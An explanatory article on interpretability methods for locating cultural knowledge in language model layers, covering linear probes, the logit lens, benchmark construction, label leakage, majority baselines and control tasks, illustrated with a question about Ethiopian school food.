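# Reading cultural knowledge layer by layer in large language models

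## What it means to read cultural knowledge from a model's layers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a set of numerical vectors to the next. The openly available models that researchers use to study culture have between 16 and 64 layers, and anyone who has a model's weights can inspect its vectors. Reading cultural knowledge layer by layer means searching these vectors for information about culture, such as which country a custom belongs to, which god a tradition places in the sky, or which rule of politeness applies. Researchers do this because they can't tell from a wrong answer alone why the model got it wrong.

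*CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with the question "What is a common school cafeteria food in Ethiopia?" A plausible answer is injera, the sour flatbread eaten with most Ethiopian meals. Explaining how a model gets from that question to that answer covers nearly everything a newcomer needs to know about how these models are built.

### From the question to the first answer token

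The model first cuts the question into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "food" is one token, and a rare word such as "injera" is usually split into several. Each token has a numbered place in the sequence, its *token position*. A chat model also adds a few tokens after the question mark to signal that an answer should begin.

The model then turns each token into a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta used throughout this research, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer revises the vector at each position. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B.

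A layer adds to the vector and does not overwrite it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as a sum:

state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other positions, while the feed-forward part works only on the vector at its own position. Each part adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a communication channel that all the layers share. Layer 25 can still read what layer 5 wrote into it, unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

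Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Because "Ethiopia" is the last word of the question, the hidden states at "school", "cafeteria" and "food" are the same at every layer whether the question ends in Ethiopia or in Japan. The country can affect the answer only if attention carries information about it from its own position to the closing tokens of the prompt, the last of which produces the first token of the answer.

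After the last layer, the model normalises the final hidden state at that last position and multiplies it by the *unembedding*, a matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 scores in Llama-3.1-8B. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If the first fragment of "injera" has the highest probability, the model appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next fragment. The model never applies the unembedding to a state from layer 15. That state can affect the answer only through what later layers compute from it and the part of it that remains in the sum.

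Models differ in their number of layers, so layers are better compared by *depth*, a layer's index divided by the number of layers, than by layer number. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) examined how three models represent countries at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B (depth 0.50), layer 26 of Google's Gemma-3-12B (0.54) and layer 36 of Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B (0.56).

Yu and colleagues trained a second language model to describe hidden states in words. For questions about Ethiopia, its descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states first named the country at layer 17.9 on average, a depth of 0.56. Descriptions of earlier layers tended to mention food, the topic of the questions, and sometimes named the wrong country, such as Kenya or Japan. The word "Ethiopia" is in the prompt, and its token carries the information from the start, so the result doesn't show that Llama first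 identifies the country at layer 18. By that layer, this particular describing model can extract more of the information from the positions it reads, which in this study come after the question.

### Three senses of cultural knowledge

These studies use "cultural knowledge" to mean recognition, recall or defaults. Recognition is identifying the culture that a text, a name or a user belongs to. The cafeteria question makes this trivial because it names the country, but a prompt that mentioned only injera would test it. Recall is producing the right answer once the culture is given, such as "injera" for Ethiopia. A *cultural default* is the culture a model assumes when the prompt names none, or falls back on when it fails. If the question left out "in Ethiopia", a model that answered "pizza" would be assuming a country the prompt didn't name.

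When a prompt doesn't name a country, a model's advice can fit some countries' norms much better than others'. Arif and colleagues gave three models everyday social situations from 75 countries, without naming the country, and had two other models judge whether the advice fitted the local norm. The advice fitted 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points.

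A model's default country depends on how one measures it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Arif and colleagues found that naming the United States shifted the hidden state less than naming any other country, as if it were already the default. In the same model, Yu and colleagues found that Japan was the most common wrong country in their verbal descriptions. The first result concerns the default when a question names no country, while the second concerns the associations that appear on the way to an answer when a question does name one. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found a similar split in outputs alone. With no clue about the user, several models guessed that the user was American but preferred metric units.

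A model can recognize a cultural association that it fails to recall. Its hidden states may link "injera" firmly to Ethiopia even though it names something else when asked for an Ethiopian dish. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested both abilities in 18 models, using mythological figures from ten cultures. They trained a classifier on the hidden states of sentences that gave a figure's name and role but not its culture. At the best layer, it picked the right culture 79% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing and 60% for a classifier that saw only the spelling of the name. When given the culture and role and asked for the figure, the models produced the right name 26% of the time, or 67% when they could choose among ten names.

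That study's title presents the gap as knowledge that the model holds but does not express. This interpretation calls for some caution because the 79% measures recognition (from name to culture), while the 26% measures recall (from culture to name). A model that links a name to Finland when it sees the name may not have that name anywhere in its hidden states when asked who the Finnish sky god is. The gap is real, but part of it comes from the difference between the two tasks.

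Recall without recognition is rarer but possible. A model whose hidden states do not separate Ethiopia from its neighbours might still produce "injera" after a stock phrase about Ethiopian stews. Chelombitko and colleagues call such cases "SurfaceLuck". A model's default answer can also hide knowledge that it is able to recall. In Arif and colleagues' study, naming the country raised the share of fitting advice by 14.5 percentage points for Llama and by more than 22 for Gemma and Qwen. In many cases, then, the models could produce the local answer but gave another one until the prompt named the country.

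A model can recognize a user's culture and recall the relevant facts but still give the wrong answer. Miao and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user drops hints about their country, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac, and then asks for a temperature, a distance or a price. The models could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. They could also identify the units each country uses, but they answered in the user's own units much less often. Prompting them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap for the larger models. In the cafeteria example, a model could similarly infer that a user who mentions Addis Ababa lives in Ethiopia, and name injera as Ethiopian food, but still suggest a sandwich for the school lunch.

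### Decodable and used

Information is *decodable* if a reader outside the model can recover it from a hidden state. It is *used* if it affects the model's output, which a researcher can test by changing the information and seeing whether the output changes. Most methods for reading layers show only that information is decodable.

These methods began outside the study of culture. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained each one separately to predict the image's label. In 2020 a forum post introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's own unembedding to hidden states from earlier layers, as if the model had to answer early. Until 2024 researchers studying culture mostly judged models by their answers, on benchmarks such as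 BLEnD, which has 500 questions about everyday life for each culture. Systematic work on culture in the layers dates from 2025, when Namazifard and Galke Poech searched for neurons tied to particular cultures.

The thermometer comparison also shows a limit of probes. A thermometer should not change the temperature it measures, and Alain and Bengio designed their probes not to influence the network. The network's output is the same with or without the probe, so the probe's accuracy cannot depend on what later layers do with the state. Researchers also fit the probe's own weights to labels they choose, so it may pick up a pattern that no later layer uses. In Alain and Bengio's experiment on handwritten digits, the random transformations in an untrained network's layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The digits became easier to decode even though the network had not yet learned to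 use anything.

As Alain and Bengio point out, layers cannot add information about the input; they can only put it into a form that a simple classifier reads more easily. A rise in accuracy from one layer to the next therefore does not mean that the model has learned something new about the input. In a language model, this holds for all token positions taken together, but a single position can gain information because attention brings it from other positions. The logit lens uses the model's own unembedding matrix, which makes it look like a view from inside the model, but the researcher applies that matrix at a point where the model does not.

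Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, directly compared what a probe can read from a model's hidden state with what affects the model's answers. The study tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of models with published training snapshots, at eight snapshots each. At every size, a probe could read the target information almost perfectly from the first snapshot, step 1,000 of 143,000, scoring at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest model's own answers started near chance, at 0.524, and reached 0.909 only at the end of training. Xun then pushed the hidden state along the direction the probe had found. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot, this moved the answer no more than a push in a random direction did.

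The tasks in that study did not involve culture, and one push at one layer is a mild intervention. Xun reads the result as evidence that a good direction for reading is not necessarily a good direction for steering, but does not claim that steering is impossible. *Language Unalignability* (2026) applies this distinction to cultural concepts and measures it as the probe's accuracy above chance minus the effect of an intervention, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A value near 1 would mean that a probe can easily detect the concept in the model but intervening on it has little or no effect. The paper proposes that culturally loaded concepts typically score high, and offers its case study as a first test of this.

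For the cafeteria question, a probe that reads "Ethiopia" from a layer-15 state shows that the country is decodable there. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher could replace that state with the one from the same question about Japan and see whether "injera" becomes less likely. If nothing changes, the answer may still depend on Ethiopia through another position or a later layer.

### Missing knowledge, or knowledge that did not reach the answer

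Suppose the model is asked what Ethiopian pupils eat and answers "ugali", a Kenyan staple made from maize. It may never have learned what they eat, or it may have learned this but something else displaced the knowledge, in which case more text about Ethiopia would do little. Chelombitko and colleagues argue that the first failure calls for further training on under-represented cultures, and the second for measures close to the output, such as retrieved documents, instruction tuning or asking in a second language. By their count, the second failure is more common in all 18 models, although the count relies on comparing recognition with recall.

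Arif and colleagues have stronger evidence because they intervened. They named the country and added a false statement about its customs, for instance that Indonesians open gifts as soon as they receive them. Llama kept its correct answer in only 25.5% of the cases it had answered correctly from the country alone. When the researchers blocked the model's attention to the false sentence, the figure rose to 88.9%. In the cases it had first answered wrongly, blocking attention added only 6.6 points. Both failures therefore occur in one model, and the intervention distinguishes them.

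The wrong remedy made Llama easier to mislead. When Arif and colleagues trained it on more examples of each country's norms, its answers when given only the country improved by 11.8 points, but the share of cases in which it withstood a false statement fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. Training that included false statements and their corrections raised this share to 85.4%. Retrieved documents, which Chelombitko and colleagues recommend among other measures, are also risky here, because all three models accepted the false norm almost every time the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs. Some of the knowledge was in fact missing, since every model gave fitting advice in fewer than 79% of cases when the country was the only cue, whatever its training.

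## Choosing the questions, the labels and the position to read

Before reading any layer, a researcher has to choose a set of questions or sentences, a label for each one, and the token positions whose hidden states to read. These choices determine which sense of cultural knowledge a study can test. The cafeteria question names Ethiopia, so it can test recall but not recognition.

### How researchers built the material

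*BLEnD* (2024) covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions and 13 languages, and focuses on knowledge rarely found in sources such as Wikipedia. The right answer to each question depends on the country. Yu and colleagues used 4,020 of its English-language questions about food, sport, holidays, education, family and work in ten countries.

Yu and colleagues built their second set of questions from CANDLE, a method for automatically collecting statements about cultures from web pages, which *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (2022) introduced. They sampled up to 40 statements per topic and country from a filtered version of the CANDLE collection and had a language model turn them into questions. For example, a statement describing sangria as a Spanish cocktail of wine and fresh fruit became a question that gives this description and asks for the drink. They told the model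 to keep every cue in the sentence, including the country, and never to write the answer, a translation of it or a near-synonym. This produced 1,916 questions, almost half of them about food or drink.

Although the two sets look alike, *BLEnD* is better for testing whether a model uses the country. Its cafeteria question has no answer unless the country is given, whereas the sangria question describes the drink so fully that a model could answer it without the word "Spanish".

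Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used CANDLE in the opposite direction, from the custom to the country. They sampled 100 of its statements for each of 22 countries and had GPT-4.1 write another 100 per country about less familiar customs, without naming the country, its cities or its famous landmarks. After a second model checked the new statements, 4,334 remained in total. They also had a model delete country names, nationalities and place names, to test whether a model could identify the country a statement came from.

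Chelombitko and colleagues took 27 roles, such as sun god, divine smith and forest spirit, from Stith Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, a catalogue of elements that recur in traditional tales. They looked up who fills each role in ten traditions and cited a primary text or scholarly book for each of the 270 entries. Because every tradition has the same 27 roles, a probe cannot separate Finnish from Egyptian entries by topic, as it could if the Finnish ones were mostly about forests and the Egyptian ones mostly about the sun.

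Arif and colleagues built CultureLens from the Cultural Atlas, a website that profiles the customs of many countries. A language model extracted single norms from the profiles of 75 countries and wrote an everyday situation for each. In a Thai example, a colleague has just presented a project plan with several errors, and the question is how to give feedback. Separate sentences state the country, the documented norm (people generally avoid direct criticism) and its opposite. Of the 9,261 situations, 3,495 also have a sentence about an underlying value. Because these sentences are separate, the researchers could give a model up to eight versions of each situation. Three annotators rated how well 200 sampled situations reflected the norm, and the average was 4.79 out of 5. They compared each situation with the documented norm, so the rating doesn't show that the norm holds in the country itself.

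| Material | Label | Already in the prompt | Sense of cultural knowledge it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLEnD* questions | Country, and accepted answers | The country, but not the answer | Recall; the default if the country is left out |
| CANDLE questions | Country, and the term missing from the sentence | The country and a description of the answer | Recall of a term from its description |
| Role grid, sentence for the probe | One of ten cultures | The figure's name, but not the culture | Recognition |
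| Role grid, question to the model | The figure's name | The culture and the role, but not the name | Recall |
| CultureLens | The documented norm; for the probe, whether the model resisted a false norm | Depends on the version: nothing, the country, a value, a true norm or a false one | The default with no cue, recall with the country alone, and whether recall survives a false claim |
| 4,334 statements | One of 22 countries | The custom, but not the country's name | Recognition |

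The probe label in CultureLens is unusual because it describes the model's behaviour rather than a country. Models resist false norms about some countries more often than about others, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the country. Arif and colleagues prevented this by ranking the probe's predictions only among situations from the same country.

### Cues that give the label away

Leakage means that something in the text reveals the label without requiring the knowledge the study is meant to test. The most obvious example is the country's name. CANDLE's statements routinely contain this name or a variant of it, because its extraction began with a search for sentences that mention a given culture.

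Khanuja and colleagues measured how this leak affects a layer reading in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into many components, each ideally with one meaning, and kept the components that carried the most information about the country label. With CANDLE's statements alone, 14.11% of these components came from layer 0, the first layer. When they added the generated statements, which contain no country names, the figure fell to 0.17%. Besides affecting accuracy, the leak therefore changes the depth at which culture seems to appear, because detecting the word "Canada" in the first layer counts as knowing something about Canada.

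Deleting the names causes other problems. In one example from the rewriting instructions, "Canadian whisky is a type of alcohol that has a smooth style" becomes "This whisky is a type of alcohol that has a smooth style", which is still labelled Canada although nothing Canadian remains in the sentence. In another, "Gelato is a must-try in Italy" loses the country but keeps an Italian word that reveals it. Many statements, such as that tea is popular, are also true of several countries, so Khanuja and colleagues consider a high probe score practically impossible on their data. Their labels overlap too. England, Scotland and the United Kingdom are separate answers, so a probe that assigns an English custom to the United Kingdom is marked wrong even though the custom does belong there. A low score on this data may therefore be due to the labels, and a probe may answer correctly because of a single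 word.

Spelling can also reveal a name's tradition. Names with many doubled vowels and the letters ä and ö are probably Finnish, and a classifier can learn this without any cultural knowledge. Chelombitko and colleagues trained one on short sequences of letters from the names alone. It identified the right tradition for 60% of the names in Latin letters and 80% in native script, where Cyrillic means Ukrainian and Devanagari means Indian. They therefore used the Latin forms throughout. Some spelling clues remain because the listed names keep their accents, as in Väinämöinen and Mātariśvan. A probe's score on such names is informative only when compared with a surface baseline.

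Repeated names can inflate a probe's score and are easy to miss. Loki and Baldr each fill three of the 27 Norse roles, and 12 of the 27 Norse entries share their name with another entry. If entries for Loki appear in both the training and test data, the probe can learn "Loki is Norse" from one and use it to classify another correctly. Repeated names also raise the score of a classifier that sees only letters, so they distort the difference between the two scores less than either score alone.

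A prompt can reveal the answer even if it doesn't reveal the culture. In the Thai example, the value sentence "Avoiding harm or offense to others is important" nearly restates the norm against direct criticism. Arif and colleagues checked how often the value sentence repeats the norm's wording. In 2,208 of the 3,495 cases the two shared no content word, and adding the value to the country still raised the share of fitting answers by 6.6 to 11.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Where they shared two or more words, the gain was 12.7 to 21.7 points. The overlap inflates the effect but doesn't account for all of it.

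The language of the question is also a cue, since a question in Amharic suggests Ethiopia before the model has processed its content. Yu and colleagues and Arif and colleagues both avoided this by asking everything in English, so their results don't show how the same models handle these customs when asked in local languages.

### Which token positions to read

Every layer has a hidden state for each token of the prompt, so a researcher must choose which states to read. Chelombitko and colleagues put each figure into a sentence such as "Ilmarinen embodies the role of smith of the gods" and averaged the states over the tokens of the name. They describe the probe as working from the name and the role. But the name comes before the role, and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the states the probe reads cannot depend on the role given in the sentence.

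The probe and the letter classifier both use only the name, so their results are directly comparable. But using only the name creates errors that no probe can avoid. Apollo, Prometheus, Deucalion, Orpheus and Semele each appear in the grid as both Greek and Roman. The hidden states for "Apollo" are identical in both entries, so a probe that gets the Greek Apollo right must get the Roman one wrong.

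Khanuja and colleagues took each sparse-autoencoder component's highest value across the statement's tokens. This detects a cue wherever it occurs, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which word matters. However, one giveaway word, such as "gelato", can determine the reading for the whole sentence.

In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is the same for every question, so its vector before the first layer is also the same. Anything that distinguishes Ethiopia from Japan here has arrived through attention, so a reading cannot simply pick up the spelling of a name. The model also produces its first answer token at this position. Arif and colleagues read it to predict whether a model would resist a false norm, and Chelombitko and colleagues used it for the logit lens.

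The weakness of reading at the last token is that the state there also reflects how the model will phrase its answer. For Qwen-3.6-27B, the logit lens gave the word "Here" for all 270 entries at every layer, because the model was going to begin with something like "Here is the answer". Chelombitko and colleagues replaced the chat prompt with an unfinished sentence ending in "is", so that the next word had to be a name, and the names then appeared in the readings. If a reading at the last token shows no sign of a god's name, the model may have been about to start with another word.

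Yu and colleagues chose a position between these two. Their prompt gives the question, then an instruction to think about the answer, state it in a single term and follow it with the reasoning. They read only the tokens of this instruction, which has the same wording every time.

CulTrace avoided the question's own tokens because it passes hidden states to the second language model, the verbaliser, which can answer questions itself. In the early layers, the states at "school", "cafeteria" and "Ethiopia" still closely reflect those words. A verbaliser that received them could reconstruct the question, answer "injera" from its own knowledge and report this as the content of the first model's hidden states.

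Yu and colleagues compared the two options. When they passed on the states of the whole prompt, the verbaliser's explanations closely matched the reasoning that the first model later wrote, at every layer. When they passed on only the states of the instruction tokens, the match was much weaker in the early layers and nearly as good in the middle and late ones. They regard the whole-prompt result as an upper limit, and the small gap in the middle and late layers as a sign that the instruction tokens contain the first model's own reasoning. But attention may also have copied the content of the question into the instruction tokens by those layers, so the verbaliser could again be answering the question itself. Questions that the first model gets wrong would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a verbaliser that describes the first model's mistake is unlikely to be relying only on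 its own knowledge.

The position also affects the layer at which a culture first becomes readable. At a name's own tokens, the spelling already distinguishes cultures before the first layer. Cultures can't be distinguished at the instruction or the last token until attention carries information there from the name. Depths measured at different positions therefore can't be compared directly, even in the same model.

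### Country as a stand-in for culture

Apart from the role grid, all of this material uses countries, or parts of countries such as Scotland, as cultural labels. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality to define cultures. In 28% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group. Nations are political units whose people do not all share one culture.

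Their deeper objection is that culture is something people do. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they argue that people create identities in interaction and can occupy several cultural roles, which a fixed list of facts about a group misses. For example, someone who says "pop" for a fizzy drink may be from the American Midwest. Once it is common knowledge that Midwesterners say "pop", people repeat this belief independently of how Midwesterners actually talk, and it ends up in web text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems that extract statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted" from such text learn stereotypes.

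This criticism applies most directly to CANDLE. The CANDLE paper warns that some of the dataset's statements reflect prejudices or are offensive even after filtering. A probe that predicts Spain from sangria shows that the model holds an association common among people who write about Spain. It is legitimate to look for such associations in a model's layers, since stereotypes have to be stored somewhere too, but it would be a mistake to report them as knowledge of how people in Spain live. The criticism applies less to BLEnD, whose questions are written by hand and concern ordinary habits, but its labels are still whole countries.

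Researchers who use countries as labels for culture defend the choice as practical. Yu and colleagues needed questions in the same format for every culture, and few datasets offer that below the country level. Khanuja and colleagues, citing Zhou and colleagues, accept that country labels flatten differences and risk reducing people to their nationality. They say their method works with any labels for which data exist, including regions and communities. Arif and colleagues present each norm as a common expectation and do not claim that everyone in a country follows it.

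Country labels can also separate groups that language labels would merge. *BLEnD*, for example, lists North and South Korea separately although both speak Korean. Country labels also capture some real differences. Arif and colleagues found that countries whose residents gave similar answers in the World Values Survey, an international poll, tended to have similar hidden states, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.52 depending on the model.

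None of these defences addresses variation within a country. The survey comparison uses national averages, and arguing that a method would work with finer labels doesn't change the published numbers. Suppose a model distinguishes Catalan from Andalusian customs but never groups them as Spanish. A probe with country labels would score poorly on Spain, and the researcher might conclude that the model knows little about the country.

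### Roles that a tradition does not have

The role grid mostly avoids modern countries, but it requires one figure for each role in every tradition, and some traditions lack one. Japanese mythology has no primordial flood story comparable to that of Deucalion, the Greek survivor. Chelombitko and colleagues recorded this as an absence instead of filling the entry with a near match. They did the same for the Finnish flood, the Mesopotamian theft of fire and the Egyptian forest spirit, and excluded all four entries when scoring the models' answers.

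Leaving out questions that have no correct name is fairer than marking every answer wrong, but the score then doesn't reflect whether a model has learned that Japan has no flood myth. The prompt couldn't elicit this knowledge anyway, because it restricts the reply to a proper name. The probe can't detect it either, because there is no name for it to read.

The scoring still had other gaps. According to the grid's notes, neither Slavic nor Egyptian mythology has a story about the theft of fire. But the Ukrainian entry for this role is Svarog, a smith god associated with heavenly fire, and the Egyptian entry is the phrase "Prometheus-equivalent". Neither entry is among the four exclusions, so a model that correctly objected to the question would lose the point. The Ukrainian entry for breaking a taboo on looking is Kupala, which is a midsummer ritual and not a person, according to the notes.

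Scholars also disagree about who fills some of the roles. Chelombitko and colleagues first listed Lada as the Ukrainian goddess of love, then replaced her with Mokosh because specialists now think "Lada" was a refrain in wedding songs that later writers mistook for a goddess. For the Finnish entry, they replaced Mielikki, a forest goddess, with Rauni, who may be only a byname of the thunder god Ukko. These disputes affect recall more than recognition. Whether "Mielikki" counts as a correct answer on the recall test depends on the choice of source, but a probe that reads "Finnish" from either name is correct.

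Borrowed figures have the reverse effect. Yanluo Wang, the Chinese king of the underworld, is the Indian god Yama, who reached China through Buddhist texts. The Ukrainian flood hero is Noi, the biblical Noah. Both are correct answers to the question about the role, so borrowing does not affect the measurement of recall. But if a probe classifies Yanluo Wang as Indian, it has detected his actual origin, and the grid still counts this as an error because it records only one tradition per entry.

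## Training a linear probe at every layer

After choosing the questions, labels and token positions, researchers most often train a linear probe on each layer. This gives a curve of accuracy against depth, which is the basis for many claims about where a model represents culture.

### From hidden states to a curve

Chelombitko and colleagues' dataset, for example, has 270 sentences about figures from ten mythologies. A researcher runs each sentence through the model once and saves the hidden state after each layer, averaged over the tokens of the figure's name. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 32 tables, one per layer, each with 270 rows and 4,096 columns.

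The researcher then runs five-fold cross-validation, dividing the rows into five equal parts with roughly the same mix of cultures in each. The probe trains on four parts (216 sentences) and predicts the labels of the fifth (54 sentences). After five rounds, every sentence has been tested once, and the average score is the held-out accuracy.

Before fitting, the researcher standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Some coordinates of a hidden state take much larger values than others and would otherwise dominate the fit. The means and standard deviations should come from the 216 training rows alone, so that the test sentences do not influence the probe.

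Chelombitko and colleagues fitted a ridge classifier, which chooses the weights that minimise

‖XW + 1bᵀ − Y‖² + α‖W‖²

X is the 216 × 4,096 matrix of training states at one layer. Y has 216 rows and ten columns, with a 1 in the column for each sentence's culture and 0 elsewhere. W holds 4,096 weights for each culture, and b holds one constant per culture, which the column of ones (written 1) adds to every row. The squared double bars mean the sum of all squared entries, so the first term is the probe's squared error and the second penalises large weights. α sets the strength of the penalty; Chelombitko and colleagues used 1.

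With standardised columns, the weights are W = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. For a new sentence with state x, the probe computes the ten scores xW + bᵀ and predicts the culture with the highest score. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, converts the scores into probabilities and penalises low probability on the correct label. It also applies the same kind of penalty to the weights.

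The researcher repeats the fit at each layer, using the same five parts, and plots held-out accuracy against depth. The layer with the highest accuracy is the *peak layer*.

### 216 sentences in 4,096 dimensions

For each culture, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers to match 216 targets. Barring coincidences, some choice of weights therefore matches every target exactly, even if each entry is assigned one of the ten cultures at random. Repeated names are the exception, because entries with the same name have the same hidden state. The probe can't fit both entries for Loki, for example, if they are assigned different cultures.

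The ridge penalty barely affects the fit. Along each independent direction in the training data, ridge regression reproduces a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the target pattern, where λ is the sum of squares of the training states along that direction. Standardised states have a total sum of squares of 216 × 4,096, or 884,736, over at most 215 directions, so λ averages about 4,100. In real hidden states, λ varies greatly across directions, but with α = 1 the regression still reproduces 95% of the target pattern along a direction with λ = 20.

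Accuracy on the training sentences is therefore worthless as evidence. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, argues more broadly that probes often reach high accuracy too easily when the task is simple and the states have many dimensions. Held-out accuracy is a better guide, because a probe fitted to die rolls will get only about 10% of the other 54 sentences right, by chance.

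As a control, the researcher shuffles the culture labels among the sentences, reruns the whole procedure and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. If the shuffled probes score clearly above chance, the procedure itself is leaking information, for instance because someone used the test labels to select features. The shuffles also show how much scores vary by chance. With 54 test sentences and ten cultures, their standard deviation is about four percentage points, so a single test score of 15% is only weak evidence that a probe beats the 10% expected by chance.

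Training a probe on shuffled labels can't reveal whether the original probe relies on a shortcut in the text, such as the spelling of a name, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to spelling as well as to any knowledge encoded in the model. A probe that detects only Finnish vowels will easily beat one trained on shuffled labels.

### The most common label

Chance is 10% only if all ten cultures are equally frequent. When they aren't, a classifier that always gives the most common label scores above 10% without using the hidden state. Its score is the majority baseline, which matters most when the label describes the model's own behaviour, because researchers can't balance those labels in advance.

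In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 everyday scenarios, each with two defensible options at opposite ends of a cultural axis. They used two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use to compare national cultures: sacred versus secular values, and obedient versus emancipative values. For the probes, they took the 120 scenarios on which their open-weight models disagreed most, 60 for each axis. The probes in effect predict which pole the model itself chose, which the paper calls recovering the axis label. Because some models choose one pole much more often than the other, the majority baseline is 90.0% for one model and 51.7% for another.

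| Model | Axis | Peak layer | Probe | Majority baseline | Extra items right, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Obedient–emancipative | 40 of 42 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sacred–secular | 37 of 42 | 93.3% | 63.3% | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Obedient–emancipative | 3 of 36 | 68.3% | 51.7% | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Sacred–secular | 27 of 36 | 71.7% | 55.0% | 10 |
| A-vibe | Obedient–emancipative | 32 of 36 | 78.3% | 55.0% | 14 |
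| A-vibe | Sacred–secular | 33 of 36 | 71.7% | 51.7% | 12 |
| T-lite | Obedient–emancipative | 22 of 36 | 95.0% | 63.3% | 19 |
| T-lite | Sacred–secular | 29 of 36 | 93.3% | 53.3% | 24 |

The highest accuracy in the table, 96.7%, is the least impressive because Gemma chose the same pole in 54 of the 60 scenarios. Always guessing that pole would get 54 right, and the probe got 58. The strongest result is T-lite's on the sacred–secular axis, where the probe got 56 right against a baseline of 32.

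Didenko and colleagues reduced the states to 128 components before fitting, but they trained each probe on only 48 scenarios. That left enough dimensions to fit any labels, so the reduction didn't rule out overfitting.

The order of the options is a more serious problem. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based rule could distinguish the poles. A probe that detected only that the model was about to pick the second option would score nearly as well as one that detected a value. The second option was also longer on average and more hedged. Didenko and colleagues swapped the options in a pilot and found no substantial effect on the models' choices, but the surviving records don't give the size of that pilot. Training the probe on scenarios in one order and testing it on the reverse order would separate position from value.

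### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising a lookup table. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. Since "walk" is usually a verb, a probe can identify the word from the hidden state and output its usual tag without using any grammatical information the model has computed.

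A *control task* is a second, meaningless task with the same inputs and outputs as the real one. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) creates one by assigning a random tag to each distinct word and then relabelling the whole corpus with those tags. "Walk" might become an adjective, and it stays an adjective in both the training and the test sentences. A probe can only get this task right by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

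Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may come from its greater capacity to memorise.

Hewitt and Liang's results on ELMo's two upper layers show that accuracy and selectivity can favor different layers. Their linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe exploits word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer. Accuracy in early layers could mislead studies of cultural knowledge in the same way.

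A probe that predicts the world region of the country named in a question could recognise the name "Ethiopia" and memorise the label "Africa". The matching control task gives each country a random region and keeps it fixed across all questions. If the probe does about as well on the random regions, its score on the real ones reflects recognition of the country's name.

Holding out whole countries tests the same thing more directly, because a probe that never saw Ghana in training can't have memorized its label. This works only for labels that several countries share. When the label is the country itself, the researcher can split by topic instead, for example by training on questions about food and testing on questions about holidays. A probe that has only linked Ethiopia with flatbread will fail on the holiday questions.

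*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the term "control task" more loosely, for a task that assigns random labels to inputs. It leaves out the condition that the same word always gets the same label. Without that condition, control accuracy falls to chance on held-out items, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a more careful adaptation. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying states from early in the chain succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The probes scored higher than the second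 control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cultural study could shuffle the country labels within each topic to measure how much of the score comes from the topic alone.

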